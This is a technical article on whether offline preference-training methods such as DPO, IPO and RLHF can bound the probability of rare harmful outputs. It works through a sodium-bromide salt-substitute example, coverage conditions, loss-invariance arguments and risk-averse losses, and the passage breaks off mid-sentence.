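# What offline preference data can guarantee about rare harmful outputs

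## Preference pairs, data coverage and tail risk

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, a person or another model marks the better one in each pair, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favour the kind of response that was preferred. The method is good at improving typical answers, but it is much less clear what it can guarantee about rare, harmful answers that are absent from the collected pairs.

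Suppose a dataset contains one pair of responses to the prompt "What can I use instead of table salt?" The preferred response recommends herbs, spices and lemon juice, and the rejected one is a curt "Just eat less salt." The dataset doesn't include a third possible response, which recommends sodium bromide, a compound that is chemically similar to table salt but poisons people who eat it regularly.

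Such an answer is plausible. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, at first with paranoia and hallucinations, and his bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they don't know for certain what ChatGPT told him. But when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

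The pair in the dataset shows that the herb answer was preferred to the curt one, but it gives no information about the bromide answer. Training on the pair will usually change the probability of the bromide answer anyway, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and the same network parameters produce every response. But no comparison directs that change. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that there is no preference signal for a response that never appears in the data.

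### From comparisons to a policy

A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before preference training.

To turn comparisons into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It gives every response a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and makes the chance that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend on the gap between the two rewards:

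$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward gap of 2 means that the better response is preferred about 88% of the time. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so comparisons only determine a response's reward relative to responses it has been compared with, directly or through a chain of other comparisons. The bromide answer doesn't appear in any comparison, so the data don't determine its relative reward.

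Given a reward, the usual aim is a policy that scores well on average without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The penalty is the reverse KL divergence, the average log ratio of policy to reference probability over the policy's own samples, and $\beta$ sets its weight. This problem has an exact solution:

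$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which then becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model recommends herbs with probability 0.6, gives the curt answer with probability 0.399 and recommends bromide with probability 0.001, and the rewards are 1, 0 and −5 respectively, with $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy then recommends herbs about 80% of the time and bromide about 3 times in a million. The probability of bromide stays above zero because the exponential is always positive. This calculation depends on the reward of −5 for bromide, which the pair in the dataset could not have supplied.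 If a reward model wrongly gave bromide the same score as herbs, the rate of bromide answers would rise from 1 to about 1.3 per thousand.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, turns the exact solution around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

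The awkward constant $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

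averaged over the dataset. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward: the policy doubles as a reward model. Each training step pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with more force on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

### Where the responses come from

DPO and the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) have the same objective and, under ideal conditions, the same solution. They train the model on different responses.

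| Method | Labelled pairs | Responses that train the policy | New labels during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF | A fixed dataset | Fresh samples from the current policy, scored by a reward model | No |
| Offline DPO | A fixed dataset | The same fixed pairs | No |
| Online DPO | Fresh pairs from the current policy | Those fresh pairs | Yes |

Two-stage RLHF first fits a reward model to the pairs by maximizing the Bradley–Terry probability of the labels, then trains the policy by reinforcement learning against that reward model. The second stage uses on-policy sampling, in which the reward model scores responses generated by the policy. The policy may therefore well produce the bromide answer during training, but the reward model that scores it was trained on the fixed pairs, which include no judgement on bromide.

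Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, define offline methods as those that draw no fresh samples from the policy during training. In the original DPO recipe, the reference model generates the pairs and people label them, but Rafailov and colleagues expected that practitioners would often reuse public datasets, which the loss permits. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists the option of using another model's responses as an advantage of DPO.

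Online DPO repeats a cycle in which the current policy writes new pairs, a person or an AI judge labels them, and the policy trains on the result. A bromide answer that turns up in a sample can therefore receive a real judgement. This requires a continuing supply of labels, which *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) calls costly and impractical in many settings. The word "online" is ambiguous in this literature, since many authors also apply it to two-stage RLHF because the policy samples during training, even though the labels stay fixed.

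### Two ways to be outside the data

"The dataset does not cover this response" can mean two quite different things.

A response can be missing from the data because the source could never have produced it. A source's support is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. If the pairs come from human writers who would never recommend bromide, or from a sampler that discards unlikely words, an answer recommending bromide lies outside the support, and a larger dataset from the same source will not include it. A language model that samples without such a cut-off gives every string at least a tiny probability, so its support includes all strings.

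A dataset can also lack a response that its source could have produced. If the reference model recommends bromide once in a thousand answers, a single pair will lack the bromide answer 99.8% of the time. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that data collection often misses responses to which the reference model gives a small probability. Even with 100,000 pairs, or 200,000 responses, a dataset has about an 82% chance of containing no example of a harmful behaviour that occurs once per million responses.

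An unseen response is any response that does not occur in the finite dataset. Almost all possible long responses are unseen. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and any dataset contains only a negligible fraction of them. Most of the unseen responses that a model actually produces are harmless and similar to seen ones, and fine-tuning would be useless if models could not generalize to them. The concern is whole kinds of response, such as those that recommend a poison, that have no examples in the data.

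Coverage also depends on which prompts a dataset contains. A dataset might hold many careful comparisons about salt substitutes but no question about removing chloride from one's diet. The man in the case report had found plenty of literature on cutting sodium and set out to eliminate chloride instead. A collection of prompts could easily lack such an unusual request, and good coverage of responses to common prompts would not make up for its absence.

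### Three coverage conditions

Theorists measure coverage of responses with a ratio of probabilities, $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, usually assuming that the reference model generated the data. A ratio of 1,000 means that the policy gives a response a thousand times as often as the data source did. The ratio matters because it multiplies the effect of errors in the reward. If the source recommends bromide once in a million answers, a badly wrong reward for bromide barely affects the average error on the data. If the policy recommends it once in a thousand answers, the same mistake adds a thousand times as much to the average error on the policy's answers.

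Three conditions on this ratio recur in the theorems. Global coverage, as Song and colleagues define it, requires a constant $C$ such that the ratio stays below $C$ for every policy, every response and every prompt that the prompt distribution can produce. Read literally, "every policy" includes any policy that always gives the same response, such as one recommending bromide, so the reference model must give each possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. With $10^{470}$ possible responses, $C$ must be at least $10^{470}$. The condition is milder if it covers only policies that training could plausibly reach, but it is hard to know how much milder.

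Local coverage requires bounded ratios only for policies within some KL distance of the reference model. This is a far smaller set of policies, but their ratios can still be large because the KL divergence weights each response by how often the policy gives it. If a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a billion to one in a thousand and otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, the ratio for that response is a million, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013. Song and colleagues note that the local constant is always finite but can be exponentially large.

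Single-policy coverage requires the data to cover only the policy one wants to match. If that policy always recommends herbs, and the reference model does so 60% of the time, the ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however rarely bromide appears in the data. Huang and colleagues use an average version of this condition, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, further averaged over prompts, and call it the gold standard for learning from fixed data. An algorithm that relies on it must avoid policies that look good but are poorly covered. This typically requires some form of pessimism, which means treating responses with little data as if they were bad.

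### Measuring the worst outcomes

The theorems that use these conditions mostly bound a shortfall in average reward, but average reward can be high even when rare outputs are disastrous. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* about safety constraints on expected harm, where many very safe responses can offset a few terrible ones. Rare failures matter when a model is used at scale. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that deployment may involve billions of queries. At one failure per million responses, a billion queries would produce about a thousand failures.

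Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, a measure from finance, is the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. In the example below, two policies answer the salt question, and the rewards are invented.

| | Reward | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbs, spices, lemon juice | 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| "Just eat less salt" | 9 | 10% | 0% |
| Sodium bromide | −90 | 0% | 0.1% |
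| **Mean reward** | | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| **CVaR, worst 1%** | | 9 | 0 |
| **CVaR, worst 0.1%** | | 9 | −90 |

The means are identical. For policy B, one tenth of the worst 1% consists of bromide answers and nine tenths of good ones, so the CVaR is 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0. At the 0.1% level, only the bromide answers remain and the CVaR is −90. An $\alpha$ much larger than the frequency of the harm therefore dilutes the harm with good answers.

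For optimization, Liu and colleagues use an equivalent formula that goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\, 0)\big]\right\}.$$

Here $Z$ is the reward of a random response and $\eta$ is an adjustable threshold. Any shortfall below $\eta$ counts against the policy. For policy B at the 1% level, $\eta = 10$ gives 10 − 100 × (0.001 × 100) = 0, as before. Both calculations assume we know how often policy B recommends bromide and that this recommendation should receive a reward of −90.

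With a fixed set of preference pairs, the probability and severity of a policy's worst outputs may both be unknown. A tail guarantee is a proven upper limit on either one. A simple argument suggests that the pairs cannot support such a guarantee. A loss that compares only collected responses leaves uncollected ones undetermined, and a risk-averse term computed from the same responses may do no better.

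Researchers have proposed three remedies. One is to sample from the policy during training, as two-stage RLHF does, so that its own outputs affect what it learns. Online DPO also obtains new labels for those outputs. Pessimistic methods keep the dataset fixed and penalize the policy for favouring responses that the data source rarely produced.

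## What pairwise losses leave undetermined

The argument that collected pairs cannot support a tail guarantee rests on a property of the training losses that a few lines of algebra can check. For each pair, the DPO loss contains four probabilities, but they combine into a single number, $h$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

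The reference model stays fixed during training, so its part of $h$ is a constant for each pair. Only the ratio of the policy's two probabilities can change the loss, so halving both leaves the loss unchanged.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, uses the same $h$ in a different way. When all the labels on a pair agree, the DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) warns that the policy may end up giving a single response every time. IPO sets a target instead:

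$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out, the best log ratio for the policy is then the reference model's log ratio plus a fixed margin. The target limits how far the preferred response can pull ahead of the dispreferred one. It doesn't fix how probable the two are together.

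*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider family of losses that contains both. Generalized preference optimization keeps $h$ and allows any convex function of it, including the one used in SLiC, an earlier method. A variant called f-DPO replaces the logarithm with another increasing function of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and this change needs a separate check.

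### Moving probability to an unseen response

Let A be the herb answer to the salt question, B the curt answer and H the bromide answer. For simplicity, we assume that no other responses exist. The dataset contains only the comparison of A with B. The table shows the reference model from the earlier example and three policies that training might produce from it, with $\beta = 1$ for DPO and $\tau = 0.25$ for IPO.

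| | A (preferred) | B (dispreferred) | H (unseen) | DPO loss | IPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.693 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.1% bromide | 0.8991 | 0.0999 | 0.001 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 0.23 |
| 20% bromide | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 1.06 |
| 90% bromide | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 5.91 |

All three policies favour A over B by nine to one, so they have the same loss. Changing $\beta$ or the reference model would change that loss by the same amount for all three. The policies differ in their KL divergence from the reference model. DPO is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence, but its loss does not compute it, and the reference model's probability for H does not appear in the formula.

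More generally, we can multiply the probabilities of all the responses that the dataset contains for a prompt by the same factor $c$ between 0 and 1, and give the freed probability to unseen responses in any proportions. This leaves every ratio within a pair unchanged, so the loss is unchanged too. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily small, no value of the loss, however low, puts an upper limit below 1 on the probability of H, and a tail guarantee would have to come from something other than the loss.

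The loss leaves even more undetermined when the comparisons for a prompt fall into separate groups. If labellers compared A with B and C with D, but neither of the first two with either of the last two, each pair's probabilities can be scaled by a separate factor without changing the loss. Many prompts have only one pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the public UltraFeedback dataset with two responses per prompt. For each of those prompts, the loss constrains only one probability ratio out of a vast number.

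The f-DPO loss also depends only on a difference within each pair, but between two values of the function that replaces the logarithm. Lowering that function's value by the same amount for every response in the dataset therefore leaves the loss unchanged. The probabilities then fall by unequal factors, since scaling them all by one factor would change the loss, and the freed probability can again go to H. How far the probabilities can fall depends on how low the function's values can go.

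The 90% bromide policy also shows why a model's ranking of pairs is a poor check on its behaviour. The policy ranks A above B, matching the labels, but the probability of A has fallen from 60% to 9%. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction, so accuracy on preferences doesn't establish that the model generates better responses. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, add that the DPO loss is lowest when the dispreferred response's probability is close to zero, whatever the probability of the preferred one.

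### More data from the same source

Does the problem go away with enough pairs? Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, consider the limit of infinite data. For a given prompt, a source $\pi_{\text{off}}$ generates all the responses, and there are so many labels that they reveal every preference probability exactly. Their Lemma 5 shows that a policy minimizing the DPO loss on two responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ must satisfy

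$$\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid x)}{\pi(a_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi^*(a_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(a_2 \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the true reward. Now hold $a_2$ fixed and let $a_1$ run through everything that the source can produce. The result is $\pi = C\pi^*$ on the source's support, with an unknown constant $C$. Outside the support the policy can be anything that makes the probabilities sum to one.

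With the rewards from the earlier example, $\pi^*$ recommends herbs 80% of the time and bromide about 3 times in a million. Suppose all the data came from human writers who would never recommend bromide. Now consider a policy with $C = 0.1$, which gives herbs 8%, the curt answer 2% and bromide 90%. It fits the data as well as $\pi^*$ does, even with infinitely many labels. To rule it out, Xiong and colleagues require that the data source can produce every response that $\pi^*$ can.

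A language model that samples without a cut-off meets that requirement, and infinite data from it would force $C = 1$. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, assume this kind of full support from the start, to avoid what they call "degenerate identifiability issues". Under that assumption IPO has a unique optimum,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{w(y)/\tau},$$

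where $w(y)$ is the chance that a labeller prefers $y$ to a random response from the source. This chance lies between 0 and 1, so the optimum cannot raise any response's probability by a factor of more than $e^{1/\tau}$. For $\tau = 0.25$ the factor is 55, which would keep the bromide answer below about 5.5% even if labellers always preferred it.

That is a kind of tail guarantee, and it comes from the same loss that allowed 90% bromide. With infinite data, the limit holds however rarely the source produces H, as long as the probability isn't zero. With a finite dataset, the responses in the data replace the source's support. If H isn't among them, the scaling argument applies in full, even if the source could have produced H.

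### A counterexample with zeros, and one without

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses this freedom to compare DPO with two-stage RLHF, whose second stage commonly uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that every policy two-stage RLHF can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some minimizers of the DPO loss.

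The first claim follows from the exact solution of the KL-regularized problem. If a policy is optimal for some reward model, its implicit reward equals that reward model up to a constant for each prompt. The reward model minimized the Bradley–Terry loss on the pairs, so the policy minimizes the DPO loss on the same pairs. For the second claim, Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses and a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

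| | $y_1$ (preferred) | $y_2$ (dispreferred) | $y_3$ (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A minimizer of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage RLHF with PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, so the policy can give 90% of its probability to $y_3$. RLHF cannot produce this policy because its exact solution multiplies each reference probability by a finite number, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, where a minimizer can give an arbitrary share of the probability to a third response and so incur an infinite KL penalty.

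The example in the table depends on probabilities that are exactly zero. Language models compute probabilities with a softmax, which is always positive, so neither the reference model nor the policy in the table could be an ordinary language model. Xiong and colleagues also restrict their analysis to policies with the same support as the reference model, which excludes this minimizer.

But a version without zeros is easy to build. Ten people compare A with B, and nine of them prefer A. The reference model gives A, B and H probabilities of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, and $\beta = 1$. The DPO loss has its minimum where $\sigma(h) = 0.9$, which means the policy makes A exactly nine times as likely as B. The policies (0.72, 0.08, 0.20) and (0.09, 0.01, 0.90) are both exact minimizers.

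The contrast with RLHF is harder to defend. When the reference model gives every response a positive probability, any policy that does the same is the exact RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward. If the policy minimizes the DPO loss, that reward fits the labels as well as any other. RLHF can therefore also put 90% probability on bromide, if its reward model happens to score bromide about 8.5 points above herbs.

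### What a reward model and a KL penalty add

The pairs don't rule out such a score, because none of them includes H. A reward model scores H by extrapolating from other text, and Xiong and colleagues note that reward models often perform poorly on responses unlike those in their training data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues list the assumption that the reward model can extrapolate to the policy's own samples as one of the two main approximations behind RLHF. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but it still has to extrapolate, because the policy assigns some probability to H.

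The difference lies in what happens to the extrapolated score. Keep the same reference model and $\beta = 1$, and suppose the reward model has correctly learned from the ten labels that A is worth 2.2 points more than B. If B's score is 0, the optimal policy recommends bromide at these rates:

| Reward model's score for H | Bromide rate after exact KL-regularized training |
|---|---|
| −5 | 1.3 per million |
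| 0 | 0.02% |
| 2.2 (same as A) | 0.18% |
| 5 | 2.9% |
| 10.7 | 90% |

Every row fits the labels equally well. A modest mistake, such as scoring bromide as highly as herbs, has a small effect because the KL penalty anchors H to its low reference probability. Only an enormous mistake makes bromide the usual answer. If all the scores for a prompt lie within a range of width $R$, then by the same reasoning as for IPO,

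$$\pi^*(H \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(H \mid x)\, e^{R/\beta}.$$

Developers don't need to know the true reward to use this limit, and they could enforce it by clipping the reward model's scores. But the limit weakens very quickly as $\beta$ falls. Pan and colleagues report that DPO is often run with $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward range of 1 allows a response's probability to increase by a factor of 22,000, so a response that the reference model gives once in a million times could rise to 2%.

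The limit also describes an exact optimum, which real training only approximates. Two-stage RLHF can move toward that optimum because the KL penalty applies when the policy generates H during training, whereas offline DPO never generates H. In a small test, Xu and colleagues trained simple neural networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using comparisons that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one group of uncovered responses from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO with the KL penalty kept their probabilities low. However, if the reward model overrates H by enough to outweigh the penalty, sampling H will reinforce it.

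### A regularizer that covers too few responses

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the missing constraint "likelihood underdetermination" and trace it to one part of the DPO loss. Suppose a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, and let $d$ be the gap between their implicit rewards. The expected loss on this pair splits into two parts and a constant:

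$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d) = -\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)d + \mathrm{KL}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \,\|\, \sigma(d)\right) + \log 2.$$

The term with $p$ pulls the gap in the direction labellers prefer. The KL term measures the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(d)$. It is smallest at $d = 0$, where the policy has the same ratio as the reference model, so it acts as a regularizer.

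Averaged over all pairs from the source, the preference term is, apart from a constant, $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)\log \pi(y)]$, where $s(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats another response from the source, minus one half. The regularizer doesn't use preferences, so it can also be computed on unlabelled responses. If it were computed over every possible response, it would be zero only when the policy equalled the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes it on just the labelled pairs, where it again depends only on gaps within pairs.

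Even without this shortcut, the preference term would not determine absolute probabilities. Guo and colleagues blame the shortcut and argue that the term would otherwise determine them, since it contains $\log \pi(y)$ itself. But the scores average to zero, so multiplying all the labelled probabilities by $c$ adds $\log c$ times zero. Neither part of the ordinary loss penalizes this scaling. A complete regularizer would tie labelled responses to unseen ones.

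The complete version has been shown to work in principle. If an optimum exists, the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ takes the same value $C$ for every unseen response. The ratio is above $C$ for labelled responses with a positive score and below $C$ for those with a negative score.

In the table of three policies, this would limit how much the bromide rate could rise. Every response except the curt one has at least $C$ times its reference probability, and the total reference probability of those responses is 0.601, so $C$ can be at most $1/0.601$, or about 1.7. The bromide rate could rise from 0.1% to at most 0.17%. The regularizer does not push training to reduce bromide relative to other unseen answers, so a harmful tendency in the reference model would largely remain. The complete term also requires a sum over all possible responses, which Guo and colleagues avoid by treating the unseen ones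 as a single response.

Other methods add a supervised term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses. This breaks the scaling argument, since H cannot exceed $1 - \pi(A)$, but the limit is nearly useless for long responses. A policy that gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9 produces the whole answer only about 3 times in 100,000, which puts the limit on H at about 0.99997.

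### A missing gradient doesn't hold a probability still

The argument so far concerns which policies have equal loss, but training follows a particular path from the reference model and may never come near the worst of them. Each training step moves the parameters in a direction set by the gradient. Pan and colleagues observe that DPO has no explicit gradient signal to make a good response more likely if the dataset lacks it. By the same reasoning, DPO has no explicit signal to make a harmful response less likely if the dataset lacks it.

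They also derive a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss, assuming that the preferred and dispreferred responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

For an absent response, both $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are zero, so the formula contains $0/0$ and gives no answer.

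Their Theorem 4.1 makes the stronger claim that a training step leaves the probability of an absent response unchanged. This cannot hold in general. The proof updates each response's log ratio separately and ignores the constraint that probabilities sum to one.

Even in the simplest softmax model, training on A and B can raise or lower H's probability, an effect the theorem does not capture. In this model, each response has one adjustable score, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. A DPO step on the pair raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves H's unchanged, but H's probability still moves because the sum of the exponentials changes. If the reference model gives A, B and H probabilities of (0.6, 0.399, 0.001), training until A is nine times as likely as B lowers H from 0.1% to 0.06%. If the reference model rarely gives the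 preferred answer, say (0.01, 0.989, 0.001), training to the same ratio raises H to 0.3%.

Neither figure is close to 90%, so in this model the starting point and the training steps protect against the worst policies that the loss allows. Real language models don't have a separate logit for each response, so a step that adjusts the scores of A and B usually shifts H's score too. This can compensate for the gap in the data, for instance if the model learns to avoid dangerous advice in general, but it can also make H more likely.

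## How far a risk-averse term reaches

A natural response to this gap is to add a risk-averse term to the loss that gives bad outcomes more weight than average ones. Whether the term affects the bromide answer depends on what it averages over. Some terms average over the pairs in the dataset, while others use the next-token probabilities along the collected responses or fresh samples from the policy.

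### Reweighting the pairs

The simplest risk-averse version of DPO replaces the average loss over all pairs with the average over the pairs that the policy fits worst. Suppose four pairs have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4. The mean is 0.5, but the average over the worst quarter is 1.4, so training would use only the last pair. Other versions give extra weight to pairs whose dispreferred response is dangerous, or to the group of prompts with the highest loss.

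All of these are functions of the same log-ratio gaps that appear in the DPO loss, one for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}} = F(h_1, h_2, \dots, h_n).$$

The scaling argument therefore still applies. For any $F$, the policy that recommends bromide 90% of the time has the same risk-averse loss as the one that recommends it 0.1% of the time. Giving one pair a weight of 1,000 makes the policy fit that pair more closely, but the data has no pair containing bromide to weight.

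A pair has a high loss when the policy disagrees with the label, even if the disagreement is only about formatting, so the pairs in the tail of the loss aren't necessarily the most harmful ones. If the dataset contains a poisonous recommendation that the policy already ranks far below its partner, that pair has a very low loss and falls outside the tail.

Extra weight on dangerous pairs can still help if the network generalizes from the collected harmful responses to similar unseen ones, but the loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

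Weights that depend on the policy's own probabilities are an exception to the scaling argument, and they can make matters worse. Suppose each pair's weight is the policy's probability of producing both of its responses. Multiplying each response's probability by $c < 1$ multiplies the weight by $c^2$. Unless the training code treats the weights as constants, training can reduce the loss by moving probability away from the responses in the dataset.

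### Every possible next token

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. A loss that uses this whole distribution at each point in the collected responses can therefore constrain tokens that appear in none of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, Ra-DPO, in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*. By "risk" they mean drift away from the reference model, which could damage the model's existing abilities.

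They measure drift along a collected response $y$ with a sequential risk ratio:

$$D(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y^{<t})}{\pi(z \mid x, y^{<t})}\right).$$

Here $y^{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$, $z$ ranges over the whole vocabulary, and $\Phi$ is a risk measure such as CVaR. If $\Phi$ were an ordinary mean, each term would be the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. The first version of the loss adds the difference between two such ratios to DPO:

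$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Ra-DPO}_1} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta h - \beta D(x,y_l) + \beta D(x,y_w)\big).$$

The second version, Ra-DPO₂, multiplies the difference by a weight $\lambda$ and treats $D(x,y_w)$ as a constant when it computes gradients.

In experiments with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that Ra-DPO₂ almost always ranked pairs more accurately than the baselines and drifted less. Its length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark was 55.7%, compared with 44.7% for DPO. They caution that the method may not be fully effective against harmful or toxic content, which it was not designed to reduce.

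They don't analyse unseen responses, but the published loss is enough to work out what happens to one. Let $s$ be the longest opening that the unseen response H shares with a collected response to the same prompt. Let $z$ be the first token that departs from it, and $v$ the remainder. Then

$$\pi(H \mid x) = \pi(s \mid x)\;\pi(z \mid x, s)\;\pi(v \mid x, s, z).$$

The ratio $D$ uses the distributions at every point along the collected responses, and these distributions determine the first two factors. No collected response continues from $s$ followed by $z$, so the last factor doesn't appear in $D$.

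Suppose the herb answer begins "You can use herbs", and the harmful one is "You can use a substitute such as sodium bromide". The reference model opens with "You can use" 70% of the time, follows that with "a" 30% of the time, and from there recommends bromide 0.2% of the time, so it recommends bromide in this way 0.042% of the time overall. If training leaves the first two probabilities unchanged but raises the last to 50%, the overall rate rises to 10.5%, 250 times as high as before. The constraint on the departing token, "a", would only keep the rate below 21%.

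That limit is tight only when the first token that departs from the collected responses is rare, as "sodium" might be after "You can use". But harmful answers can also start with ordinary words. With only two collected responses to a prompt, most other responses depart from both within a few tokens, and everything after that is unconstrained.

Even at the departing token, the effect depends on the sign of each $D$ term in the loss. The loss falls when $D(x,y_l)$ falls, but in the first version it also falls when $D(x,y_w)$ rises. Where the two responses share an opening, the contributions from that opening cancel.

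| Where the unseen response departs | Ra-DPO₁ | Ra-DPO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| After an opening found only in the preferred response | Encourages drift | No effect |
| At the first token, or after an opening that both responses share | No effect | Discourages drift |
| After an opening found only in the dispreferred response | Discourages drift | Discourages drift |

"You can use sodium bromide" starts like the preferred answer and then diverges from it, whereas the curt answer begins with "Just". Neither version of the risk-averse term penalises the word "sodium" at the point where they diverge, and the first version favours any increase in measured drift.

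Where the term does discourage drift, raising a rare token costs little, because the average is taken under the reference model. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.1% to 10% and all other tokens shrink in proportion. With an ordinary mean, $D$ increases by

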